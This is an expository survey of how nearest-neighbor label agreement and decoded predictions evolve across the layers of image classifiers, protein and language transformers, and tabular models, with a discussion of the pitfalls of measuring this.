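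Comparing cosine with Euclidean distance is a common test of robustness, but these distortions weaken it. Both measures square the coordinates, so a dominant coordinate can mislead both in the same way. The study of tabular networks described earlier got almost the same agreement from the two measures, which is reassuring only about the choice between them. In Parupudi's nine affected networks, Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine. A more informative test would repeat the reading with a rank-based measure or with the sum of absolute differences, which Murali and colleagues used throughout.

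### Checks for a careful reading

The most basic comparison is with an untrained network. It has the same layers but random weights, so any agreement among neighbors' labels comes from the pixels and the architecture. Baldock and colleagues plotted the accuracy of k-NN probes in freshly initialized VGG16 networks next to that in trained ones. Only the difference between the two curves is due to training. Without this comparison, one might think the first layers of a trained network had learned a grouping that was already present in the raw images.

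Shuffling the labels tests the readout itself. One keeps the trained network and the stored representations fixed, randomly reassigns the labels among the training examples, and recomputes the profile. Training a network on shuffled labels is a different experiment, because it changes the representations. Shuffling preserves the class sizes and the hubs but breaks every link between position and label. Averaged over many shuffles, the share for each label should match that label's frequency in the training set. The shares can still vary widely between shuffles, because a hub that sits in 84% of the neighborhoods shifts all of them at once when its label changes. A profile has to rise well above this spread to mean anything. Doimo and colleagues used a related baseline, with neighbors reassigned at random, when they studied how plain the neighbors were at each layer.

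Checking for hubs requires counting how many neighborhoods each training example appears in at each layer. If a few examples dominate, one can remove them and repeat the vote. Based on Parupudi's control, one can also remove the same number of randomly chosen examples in a separate run. If prediction depths change only when the hubs are removed, the hubs were responsible.

The distances to the neighbors matter as well as their labels. Thirty neighbors that are barely closer to the input than the rest of the training set are poor evidence, even when they all have the same label. The tool built by Meng and colleagues displays a histogram of these distances so that users can judge whether the vote is reliable.

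The reading for a single image should also hold when the arbitrary settings change. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares the neighbors of words inside language models with neighbors found from the models' behavior, repeats its analysis for six neighborhood sizes from 5 to 200 and always excludes the word itself. An image's prediction depth should likewise be computed with several values of $k$, at least one distance measure that doesn't square the coordinates, and networks trained from different random starting points. If the depth is 3 under some settings and 9 under others, it should be reported as a range from 3 to 9.

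## Image classifiers: where neighbors begin to share a class

In ResNet152, few of an ImageNet photograph's nearest neighbors share its true label until the last ten or so layers, where most suddenly do. In networks trained on smaller data sets, the accuracy of a vote among the neighbors rises more steadily from the first layers to the last. The networks may behave differently, or researchers may have measured similar behavior in different ways.

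### The late jump in ResNet152

Doimo and colleagues measured the share of same-class images among each photograph's 30 nearest neighbors, averaged over 90,000 photographs, 300 from each of 300 randomly chosen classes. The photographs were training images, so the shares may be higher than they would be for new images.

ResNet152 has 50 blocks of three layers each, and the measurements are taken at block outputs. The average share stays close to zero for most of the network and is only 0.10 at layer 142. Doimo's thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, gives later values of about 0.2 at layer 145, 0.5 at layer 148, 0.7 at layer 151 and 0.83 at the output. Most of the increase therefore happens in the last three blocks.

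The neighborhood overlap between each layer and the output is also close to zero up to layer 142. It reaches 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152. The only step between those two layers is averaging, which replaces each feature's 7 by 7 grid of numbers, one for each region of the picture, with its mean. This step has no trained weights, yet it more than doubles the overlap. The change therefore appears late partly because the earlier layers are compared using full grids, which can differ when the same feature appears in a different place.

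Neighbors change slowly through most of the network. The first layer replaces about 80% of them, but after that, consecutive readings share about 95% of their neighbors, and it takes 20 to 30 layers to replace half. Right after layer 142, the shared portion drops to 55%. One stage of the network ends at that layer, and the next stage has smaller grids and more features. Neighbors also change noticeably at the earlier stage boundaries, so the resizing may account for part of this drop. It can't account for the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 between layers 145 and 151, because the grids stay the same size there.

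The images change at different layers. At layer 142, most have almost no neighbors from their own class, and a few have many. At layer 151, the images fall into two groups, one in which almost no neighbors share the image's class and one in which almost all do. Doimo and colleagues compared this to nucleation in a freezing liquid, where small ordered clusters appear while the rest is still disordered.

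### Animals and artifacts separate before single classes

The networks sorted the photographs more coarsely before neighbors began to share a class. To detect this, Doimo and colleagues looked for density peaks, regions where images lie closer together than in the surroundings. Roughly, an image is the top of a peak if it lies in a denser spot than all of its neighbors. Every other image joins the same peak as the nearest image in a denser spot, and two peaks merge if the dip between them is too shallow to be statistically reliable. The researchers used labels only afterward, to check what each peak contained.

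The two groups of light and dark pictures found in pixel space disappear by layer 34. At layer 97 two large peaks appear, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artifacts, and at layer 142 they still hold 97% of the images. The peaks separate animals from artifacts only roughly, and the adjusted Rand index for this split reaches 0.22 (1 is a perfect match between two groupings, and about 0 is a random one). For the 300 classes, the index is still about 0 at that stage.

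After layer 142 the two peaks break up, but similar classes stay together at first. One peak at layer 145 contains Samoyeds, keeshonds and chows, and another contains minivans, convertibles and station wagons. By layer 148 some classes, such as piggy banks and beer bottles, have their own peaks. Layer 152 has roughly one peak per class, and the index for the 300 classes rises to 0.55 near the end of the network.

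The layer where neighbors begin to share a class depends on how finely people have divided the classes, even if the network and its representations stay the same. A Samoyed image whose 30 neighbors are all keeshonds and chows has a same-class share of 0, and so does one whose neighbors are all piggy banks. If the labels were "animal" and "artifact", the first image's share would be 1 and the second's would still be 0.

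### Other networks trained on ImageNet

Doimo and colleagues found the same pattern in six ResNet and VGG networks, where agreement stays near zero for a long stretch of layers and then rises sharply near the output. The thesis extends the comparison to ten convolutional networks, which build each feature from small adjacent regions of the picture. In the deeper networks, the rise is more abrupt and comes later as a fraction of total depth. The curves also kept their shape when the number of images varied, with $k$ held at a tenth of the images per class and the ratio of classes to images per class held constant. The shape is therefore not an accident of the particular sample size, but this test doesn't show what would happen with many more images of the same 300 classes.

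Final agreement varies widely. It is 0.37 in AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, and 0.80 in VGG19.

Vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and let every patch draw on all the others, behave differently from convolutional networks. In the 24-block transformer in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, the same-class share is already about 0.4 midway through, levels off near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and ends at 0.75. This transformer classifies new images more accurately than VGG19 (85% against 74%), although its final same-class share on training images is lower. For the transformer, Doimo compared a single list of 1,024 numbers that the network uses for its final prediction, but for the convolutional networks he compared full grids. Averaging the grids is enough to change many neighbors in ResNet152, so the contrast between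 the two architectures may be partly due to this difference in what was compared.

Another transformer, iGPT, is trained to predict the next pixel, without class labels. Its same-class share still rises to 0.35 at layer 20, almost as high as at AlexNet's output, and then falls to zero. Since iGPT doesn't classify images, this rise can't mark where a class decision forms. Neighbors can come to share a label because images of the same kind of thing are similar in ways that are useful for the network's task.

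Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, found a similar shift from appearance to meaning in images that the classifiers hadn't seen in training. In early layers, over 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbors shared its category for color warmth, edge density or texture, against about 15% by chance. This share fell in later layers of the two classifiers they tested. To measure meaning, they took 50 images that several people had named and checked how many names each image shared with its neighbors. Shared names became more common with depth in both classifiers and in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, but peaked in the middle layers of iGPT. The shift is therefore not just a result of testing networks on labels they have learned, though 50 images are too few to locate it precisely.

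### Steadier rises on smaller data sets

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, measured how often the neighbors' vote at each layer matched a test image's true label. They trained a 28-layer Wide-ResNet, a relative of ResNet152, on each of three data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). Before searching for neighbors, they averaged each feature's grid to one number. The vote's accuracy rose with depth for $k$ = 1, 5, 30 and 100.

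The vote among neighbors took more layers to become accurate on harder data sets. It became accurate in the second of the network's three groups of layers for MNIST, in the third for CIFAR-10, and one unit later still for CIFAR-100. Cohen and colleagues describe the improvement as gradual, but on CIFAR-100, their hardest data set, the vote became accurate only near the end of the network, much as in ResNet152.

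*Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* reports how often the nearest neighbor's label matches the network's prediction, not the true label. On MNIST, the rate is already 0.962 at the first reading and reaches 0.998 at the last. On CIFAR-10, with a different network, it is 0.328 after the first convolution and 0.756 after the three main blocks. It rises clearly again to 0.877 after a step that includes averaging the grids, and is 0.881 at the last layer. There are no readings inside the blocks, so it is unclear whether the rise from 0.328 to 0.756 was steady or sudden.

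These studies used different networks, so the data set may not be the only reason their results differ from those on ImageNet. Doimo and colleagues controlled for this by training ResNet152 itself on the smaller data sets. On MNIST, the same-class share was about 0.78 in pixel space and reached 1 by layer 34. They then made the digits harder to classify by shrinking them and moving them to random positions, which lowered the share in pixel space to about 0.17. On these digits and on CIFAR-10, the share began to rise at layer 34. On ImageNet, it didn't begin to rise until layer 142 and then rose sharply, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the jump.

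Architecture still matters on smaller tasks. Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, adapted ImageNet networks to medical images and took a vote among 200 training images at each depth. The vote improved gradually with depth in the convolutional networks, while in the vision transformers it improved quickly and then leveled off.

### A law of data separation, and its exceptions

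A steady improvement can be steady in amount or steady in proportion. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found the second kind. They measured how widely images scatter around their class average compared with how far apart the class averages are:

$$D_\ell = \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(S_W S_B^{+}\bigr), \qquad D_\ell \approx \rho^{\,\ell} D_0.$$

$S_W$ describes the scatter within classes and $S_B$ the scatter between class averages. The plus sign marks a generalized inverse, so the formula in effect divides $S_W$ by $S_B$, and the trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ turns the result into a single number. A small $D_\ell$ means the classes form tight, well-separated clusters at layer $\ell$. According to the law, every layer multiplies $D$ by about the same factor $\rho < 1$.

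In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, $\rho$ was 0.818, so $D$ halved about every three and a half layers. At that rate, 19 layers reduce $D$ to $0.818^{19} \approx 0.022$ of its original value, a 45-fold reduction. The fit was close in nine such networks, with a correlation of −0.997 or stronger between the layer number and the logarithm of $D$.

The law holds only under certain conditions. In the 20-layer network it emerged only after about 100 passes through the training data, and it failed without batch normalization, a step that rescales each feature during training. In residual networks it held from block to block but not from layer to layer. He and Su tested it on training images from small data sets, so it may not apply to ResNet152 on ImageNet.

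Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, tested the law further and reported that "just as many networks do not abide by it". They trained the same kind of network on MNIST while varying how strongly each layer departs from a linear function and how much randomness the training involves, for example from a high learning rate or small batches. The later layers did most of the separating when nonlinearity was strong and randomness was low, and the early layers did when nonlinearity was weak and randomness was high. Between these extremes, the layers contributed about equally, and those networks were the most accurate on test images. Training settings can therefore change where in the network classes separate, even when the task and the number of layers stay the same.

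Wang, Li and colleagues proved a related result for deep linear networks, whose layers contain no nonlinear step, in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023). They assumed that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and that the trained weights are small, balanced across layers and close to low rank. Under these conditions, the spread within classes relative to the spread between them shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer, while the angle-based separation between class averages grows by a roughly constant amount per layer. Two reasonable measures of the same layers therefore give different curves, one roughly exponential and one roughly straight.

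### How a steady process can look sudden

Neighbor agreement can jump even when the classes separate at a constant rate. Suppose the distances from an image to others in its class follow a normal curve, and its distances to all other images follow another of the same width but with a larger average. Let $z$ be the difference between the two averages, divided by the width. In a simple model where each class is a round cloud of fixed dimension, $z$ doubles whenever the ratio of within-class to between-class variance halves. The table gives the expected share of same-class images among 30 neighbors, first for 300 classes of 300 images, as in the ImageNet sample, and then for 10 classes of 5,000, as in CIFAR-10.

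| $z$ | 300 classes of 300 | 10 classes of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each row represents the same proportional progress. Agreement rises early and fairly evenly with 10 classes, but with 300 classes it stays below 0.1 for four rows, then jumps to 0.54 and 1.00. The rise comes late because the larger problem has about 300 images from the right class and 89,700 others, so a small advantage in distance barely increases the right class's share of the 30 nearest neighbors.

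This effect probably explains only part of the jump in ResNet152. For the share to rise from 0.10 to 0.7 in three blocks, $z$ would have to grow by about 27% per block. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of more than 100,000 over 50 blocks, whereas it grew by a factor of 45 in He and Su's 20-layer network. So the last blocks of ResNet152 probably separate single classes faster than the earlier ones.

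When there are many classes, the right label can also win the vote even if only a few neighbors have it. Vote accuracy, which Cohen and colleagues plot, can therefore rise in earlier layers than the share of neighbors with the right label, which Doimo and colleagues plot. Comparing the two curves directly would exaggerate the difference between the networks.

The strongest evidence that the measure matters comes from ResNet152, where Doimo measured neighbor agreement and also trained linear classifiers on the layers. The classifiers used the same 90,000 photographs, with a sixth of them for testing. Their accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost in a straight line with depth, although neighbor agreement stayed low until layer 142. The classifiers' accuracy at telling animals from artifacts leveled off around layer 124. They used averaged grids and could learn from labels which features to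 emphasize, while the neighbor search used full grids and weighted every number equally. Class information thus became easier to extract throughout the network, but it dominated the distances between images only near the end.

Whether the change across layers looks gradual or sharp also depends on which images a similarity measure compares. ResNet152's layers become steadily more like the output from early on when measured with linear centered kernel alignment, which compares the overall arrangement of the images in two layers. A version limited to very close images shows a sharp transition, which becomes sharper as the limit is tightened.

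Some differences come from the networks themselves. Mahaut and Baroni compared nearest neighbors between layers and found that they changed smoothly in vision transformers but irregularly in ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, where neighbors could change greatly at one layer and partly change back at the next. Not all transformers show a gradual rise, though, and how sudden it looks can depend on the training method. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) uses nearest neighbors to classify small patches of street scenes. In a transformer trained with labels, performance improved slowly up to layer 8 and then leveled off. In DINOv2, which was trained without labels, the score for patches showing buses, which measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap, jumped from 0.059 at layer 9 to 0.729 at layer 12. On this and other hard categories,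 DINOv2 caught up with the label-trained transformer at layer 10 and then pulled ahead, but on the five easiest, which include road and sky, it caught up only at the last layer.

So the two sets of findings are compatible. The neighbors of ImageNet photographs change abruptly at layer 142 of ResNet152, but earlier layers may already contain information about the photographs' classes, and later layers may still change the network's answer.

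### What an average leaves out

Whether the average share of same-class neighbors rises suddenly or gradually, it doesn't show how any single image changes. Suppose ten images each switch from no same-class neighbors to only same-class neighbors in one step, but at different layers. The average then rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, even though each image changed abruptly. Ten images that all improved slowly together would produce the same line.

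The average can also be far from the values for individual images. At layer 151 of ResNet152, the average share of neighbors from an image's own class is about 0.7, but many images have a share close to 0 or 1. If every share were either 0 or 1, 70% of the images would have only neighbors from their own class and 30% would have none.

If the true label's share is 0, the image's neighbors may come from many other classes or all from one wrong class. Cohen and colleagues found that when their Wide-ResNet misclassified a CIFAR-10 test image, the neighbors' vote at the last hidden layer gave the same wrong label 96.5% of the time. An average of true-label shares counts such an image as lacking agreement, even if all its neighbors have the label the network predicted.

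Averaging accuracy over a thousand classes can also hide large swings in a single class. Mahaut and Baroni trained linear classifiers to recognize one class at a time. In ConvNeXt, accuracy for pizza reached 100% at an early layer, fell to 50% for several layers and then repeatedly spiked. They tested on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images, which includes only about five pizza images, so some of these swings must be noise. But the same test gave smoother curves for most classes in the vision transformer and iGPT, so noise is unlikely to explain all of them.

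## Transformers for language, proteins and tables

An image classifier learns from labeled pictures and produces one representation of a picture at each layer. A transformer language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer produces a separate list of numbers for every token. It learns by predicting the next token of ordinary text, so its training examples have no labels like "cat" and "dog". Before reading neighbor labels in such a network, researchers have to decide which token represents the input, which examples count as neighbors, and what the labels are.

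### Choosing a token, neighbors and labels

In a language model that processes text from left to right, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. The model also predicts the next word from the last token. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) therefore used the last token of each prompt in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. BERT, an older transformer in which every token can draw on every other, adds a special token to each text, and classifiers built on BERT use that token as a summary. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) averaged over all tokens in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* so that they could compare proteins of different lengths. The choice can change the neighbors, because the last token may mostly reflect what comes next,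 while an average reflects the whole text.

The original procedure takes neighbors from the training set, which is rarely practical for a language model because its training text is enormous and often secret. Researchers instead use a smaller collection, such as labeled examples from a later round of training, the other questions in a test, or examples supplied in the prompt. Because neighbors from a test had no part in training the network, their labels can show how the network arranges inputs but not which training examples support a prediction.

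The hardest choice is how to label the texts. Researchers usually choose coarse labels, such as a text's topic, its sentiment or the letter of the right answer. The most literal label would be the next token, but vocabularies range from about 50,000 to more than 250,000 tokens, so most texts would have few neighbors with the same label, and "big" and "large" would count as a disagreement. An answer such as "New York City" also takes several tokens, each of which the model predicts separately.

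In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) passed 2,048 web texts through 24 language models and found each text's ten nearest neighbors at every layer. They used no labels, but one of their examples shows how much agreement between neighbors depends on the choice of labels. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the neighbors of a text about ice climbing included a report on criminal charges, a baking quiz and a piece on American politics. With topic labels, agreement would be very low. But many of these texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so labels for how a text ends would give much higher agreement.

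At layer 30 the ten neighbors were all different, and Wolfram and Schein found no obvious feature that they shared. However, the neighbors weren't random. Seven of Llama's ten neighbors at layer 10 were also among the ten at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which a different company trained. Two random lists would share about 0.05 neighbors on average. A language model's layer may therefore have structure even when agreement is low, if the labels don't match what the layer groups together.

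These choices are easiest for a text classifier trained on labeled examples. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) studied BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They took neighbors from the training set. For the representation, they used BERT's special token at the last layer, which worked better than the alternatives they tried.

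In one case, BERT wrongly predicted that two sentences contradicted each other. The first described a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and in the second, his feet were not touching the ground. The four nearest training examples all mentioned clothing colors and were labeled "contradiction", which suggested that BERT had learned to associate colors with that label.

Rajani and colleagues also removed the 10% of the 1,666 training examples that appeared most often as neighbors, then trained BERT again. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. So examples that appear in many neighborhoods can be important for training, although the plain pictures that act as hubs in ResNet152 seem not to be. This early work used only one layer, so it can't show at which layer neighbor labels begin to agree.

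### Proteins: agreement in the middle of the network

Valeriani and colleagues followed neighbor labels through every layer of ESM-2, a series of transformers for proteins. Its tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and it learns to predict amino acids hidden during training. The labels were superfamilies, groups of proteins with a common ancestor and a similar structure, even if their sequences now look very different. The researchers found the ten nearest neighbors of each of 10,256 proteins from 288 superfamilies. They left out neighbors from the same family, a closer group within the superfamily, so that the test measured only distant relationships.

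At the input, the neighbors carried no information about these relationships. Agreement then rose smoothly over roughly the first third of the network, stayed at about 0.8 through the middle, and dropped to about 0.4 at the last layer. The neighbors themselves changed most in roughly the same parts of the network. In the first 40% of the layers, consecutive layers shared only about half of their neighbors. In the middle of the larger models, they shared more than 90%, and near the output the neighbors changed quickly again.

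The late drop makes sense because ESM-2 predicts missing amino acids, not superfamilies. A protein's ancestry helps with that prediction, but the last layers have to represent which amino acid fits each gap, and proteins that are similar in that respect may not be related. In an image classifier, agreement is usually highest near the output because the researcher's labels are also the network's possible answers. When the labels differ from the possible answers, the layer with the most agreement may be far from the one where the decision forms.

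In practice, finding related proteins through the single nearest neighbor was about 6% more accurate with a middle layer of another protein model than with its last layer. Valeriani and colleagues also found a way to locate such layers without labels by using the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. In ESM-2, this dimension rose to between 20 and 32, depending on the model's size, and then fell to between 5 and 7. Agreement was highest where the dimension was low.

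The same connection appeared in iGPT, the transformer that predicts pixels. Agreement with image classes peaked about 40% of the way through the network in all three versions, and the peak was lower in the two smaller versions (0.15 and 0.27) than in the largest. The curves for ESM-2 and iGPT kept their shapes for values of $k$ up to 50. In a preliminary test on Llama-2-70B, a language model, agreement on whether sentences were positive or negative peaked about 30% of the way through.

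### Topics in early layers, answers in later ones

A multiple-choice question can be labeled by its subject and by its right answer. In a 2024 study of language models, Doimo and colleagues used both labels for 9,181 questions from MMLU, a test with 57 subjects and four possible answers to each question, labeled A to D. They looked for density peaks, as in the earlier work on ResNet152, and used the adjusted Rand index to compare the peaks with each set of labels. The index measures clusters rather than taking a vote among neighbors, but both methods depend on which inputs lie close together.

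They compared two ways of preparing a model for the test: few-shot prompting, which puts some solved questions in the prompt and leaves the weights alone, and fine-tuning, which trains the weights on solved questions. With five solved questions in the prompt, the early layers grouped the questions by subject. In Llama-3-8B the index for subjects reached 0.82, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. At layer 4, 75 of the 77 peaks drew more than 80% of their questions from one subject, and peaks for related subjects, such as chemistry and physics, lay near each other.

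The prompts may explain part of this result. The solved questions came from a collection with only five per subject. If each prompt used examples from its own subject, as is usual, all the questions in a subject came with the same five examples, and their last tokens could be close partly because of this shared text. Using examples from other subjects would help test this.

Fine-tuning mainly changed the later layers. In the second half of the network, the peaks began to match the answers, with an index of about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B and 0.45 in Llama-3-70B. With few-shot prompting, the index for answers stayed below 0.05 in Llama-3-8B, even though the prompted and fine-tuned versions were about equally accurate. In Llama-3-70B, prompting produced nearly as much grouping by answer as fine-tuning.

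A model can pick the right letter without grouping its questions by letter. The output layer needs only to put each question on the correct side of a boundary, and many questions can lie close to that boundary without forming separate clusters. Comparing neighbor labels in the prompted Llama-3-8B could therefore easily miss the answer at layers that already contain it. Subject labels have the opposite problem, because neighbors can agree strongly on "chemistry" in an early layer whether or not the model has chosen between A and C.

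### Tables: neighbors supplied in the prompt

Transformers for tables avoid many of these difficulties, because each row of a table has one label from a short list. A row might describe a patient by age and blood pressure, with the label "ill" or "healthy". The network receives labeled rows, called context rows, and unlabeled rows, called query rows. It predicts the missing labels in one pass, with no further training.

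*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* includes a layer-by-layer analysis of neighbors in one such network, TabICL. The neighbors of a query row are context rows from the same prompt, so they weren't in the data used to train the network. They still affect the prediction directly, because they are the network's only source of information about what the labels in this table mean. TabICL compresses each row into a single list of numbers, adds the labels to the context rows, and then passes all rows through twelve layers.

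The researchers used 49 data sets with five random seeds each. At every layer, they took a vote among the labels of the five context rows nearest to each query row and measured how often the result matched TabICL's prediction. The table shows results for cosine distance, except for the raw input, which uses Euclidean distance. It also gives the vote's accuracy against the true labels and the accuracy of a simpler rule that picks the class whose average representation is nearest.

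| Layer | Vote matches prediction | Accuracy of vote | Accuracy of nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 0.817 | 0.772 | – |
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.827 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| 3 | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
| 4 | 0.890 | 0.832 | 0.802 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.822 |
| 7 | 0.908 | 0.840 | 0.830 |
| 8 | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.831 |
| 9 | 0.924 | 0.847 | 0.832 |
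| 10 | 0.922 | 0.849 | 0.845 |
| 11 | 0.934 | 0.855 | 0.851 |
| 12 | 0.936 | 0.857 | 0.854 |

The researchers describe this as "continuous refinement" rather than a late, sudden change. The vote already matches most predictions before the first layer, and no step after layer 1 adds more than 0.02. Agreement dips slightly at layers 4, 8 and 10, and about two-thirds of the gain across the twelve layers comes in the last four, but there is no jump like the one in ResNet152. The largest change, about 0.07, comes between the raw input and the first layer. Part of it may occur because the representations of the context rows include their labels from the first layer on.

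An agreement of 0.8 is less impressive when most rows have the same label. On average, the most common label covered half of the rows in a data set, but in ten data sets it covered more than 70%, and in one it covered 93%. About five more query rows in every hundred match at layer 12 than at layer 1, but because these figures are averages, they don't show whether the same rows keep matching in between.

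The nearest class average improves from 0.760 to 0.854 across the layers, while the vote rises only from 0.827 to 0.857. Measured by the vote, TabICL has almost finished at layer 1, but the class averages still have much room to improve. One possible reason for the difference is that a class can begin as several separate groups. A row's nearest neighbors may then share its label from the start, while the class average falls between the groups and becomes useful only when later layers bring them together.

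Two other networks in the study have very different profiles, although all three are about 86% accurate on the 49 data sets. In Mitra, the vote matched the prediction for 64% of query rows at the first layer, 84.5% at the seventh and 77.7% at the twelfth. In TabPFN, the vote of five neighbors matched the prediction for 81% of rows in the raw data but for 56% at the last layer. Prediction depth would be undefined for the other 44%, unless one added a reading closer to the output.

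TabPFN does seem to use something like a vote, but one weighted by attention rather than limited to the nearest rows. Attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information, gives each row a set of weights for how much it draws on the others. When the researchers weighted the context rows' votes by the attention weights from TabPFN's tenth layer, the result matched the network's predictions 87% of the time, compared with 77% for an ordinary vote among the five nearest rows at that layer. Distances at the previous layer explained about half of the variation in the attention weights. The network therefore relies on a learned kind of similarity that Euclidean and cosine distance capture only partly.

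### Decoding each layer into words

For language models, researchers more often read the layers in a way that needs no neighbors. The output step turns the last layer's representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that same step to an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. For the representation $r_\ell$ of the last token,

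$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(r_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r_\ell),$$

where LayerNorm rescales the representation and $W_U$ contains the network's output weights.

This works badly in some models, because different layers can represent the same information in different ways. In the model BLOOM, the top-scoring token in more than half of the layers was often just the last token of the input. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a small translation step for each layer:

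$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(r_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell\, r_\ell + b_\ell).$$

They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Because the target was the model's own prediction and not the correct next word, the translation is less likely to learn information that the model lacks.

Belrose and colleagues then adapted prediction depth from Baldock and colleagues, replacing the neighbors' vote at each layer with the top-scoring decoded answer. They tested it on Pythia 12B, a language model with 143 saved versions from different points in training. For each question, they found the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. Questions that the model settled later in training tended to have greater prediction depths. The rank correlation was positive on all eleven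 tasks with reported results, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. Baldock and colleagues had found the same relationship in image classifiers with k-NN probes, so the relationship doesn't depend on using neighbors.

The depth measured for a given question depends on the decoder. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens, for the same model and examples. Depth reflects when an answer settles, not whether it is right. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the correlation was 0.50, although the model answered only 21% of the questions correctly.

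Decoding can also show accuracy falling partway through a network. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models prompts with up to 40 solved examples and then a new case to classify. In each prompt, the examples' labels were either all correct or wrong in a consistent pattern, such as every sport labeled as an animal. When the early layers were decoded with the logit lens, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two data sets. After that point, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones.

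Skipping everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on the misleading prompts from 37% to 48%, and lowered it only from 65.5% to 64% on correct prompts. This resembles the pattern Papernot and McDaniel expected in mispredictions, where lower layers favor the right answer and higher layers favor the wrong one. But the errors came from prompts designed to cause them, and the curves are averages, so ordinary mistakes may develop differently. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to find a similar decline in accuracy in three models on which the logit lens didn't work.

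### Early guesses and the use of depth

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on Wikipedia texts to examine what the early layers of four language models contain before the final answer appears. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-scoring tokens were among the ten most common in the language, such as "the", compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, a different token had replaced about 80% of these early ones. They concluded that the model first predicts common words and then refines its predictions as it processes the context.

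The lens could also rank "the" first when the model has made no guess at all. If a layer contained no usable information about the next word, the best possible translation would ignore $r_\ell$ and use $b_\ell$ to reproduce the overall frequency of each word, which would put "the" first. Gupta and colleagues tested a related concern, that the lens favors common words because it is trained on them more often. They trained a new lens that gave "the" a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. Extra training on common words is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the test doesn't show that later layers take up an early guess and revise it.

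The same problem affects the comparison between easy and hard words. On average, words like "the" first became the top prediction at about layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20. Gupta and colleagues concluded that models use fewer layers for easier predictions. But if "the" is the default prediction at every early layer, it will seem to settle early whenever it is also the final prediction. Similarly, a very common class produces misleadingly low prediction depths in k-NN probes.

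In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) intervened on the layers and reached a different conclusion. They found that the depth of processing doesn't change with the complexity of the input, and that the second half of the layers doesn't build further on results from earlier layers. The two findings are easier to reconcile if decoding shows only when a word becomes readable, because a word can be readable at layer 5 while the remaining layers do as much processing as for any other word.

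On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found two phases. In roughly the first half of the network, the permitted answers, such as A to D, rose to the top of the ranking, and the model chose among them later. To check this without the lens, they took the representation from a question about sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. In three of the four models, this change came at about the layer the lens had indicated. In Llama-3-8B, the lens placed it too late, partly because "neutral", which wasn't a permitted answer, ranked near the top.

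### What each reading misses

Neighbor labels can reveal groupings that don't appear in a model's decoded tokens. With five examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B groups MMLU questions by subject at layers 3 and 4. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the top tokens decoded from the same model's early layers on an MMLU question are fragments such as "The" and quotation marks. Someone using only the lens might conclude that these layers had barely processed the question. ESM-2 is a clearer case because its vocabulary consists of amino acids and has no token for a superfamily.

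Decoding can show the choice between possible answers even when inputs with the same answer don't lie close together. It also works on a single input, without stored examples or a choice of distance, so hubs and dominant coordinates can't distort a vote. But it can't find similar training examples, like the ones that revealed BERT's association between colors and contradictions. It also misses any information that the translation step can't turn into a next word.

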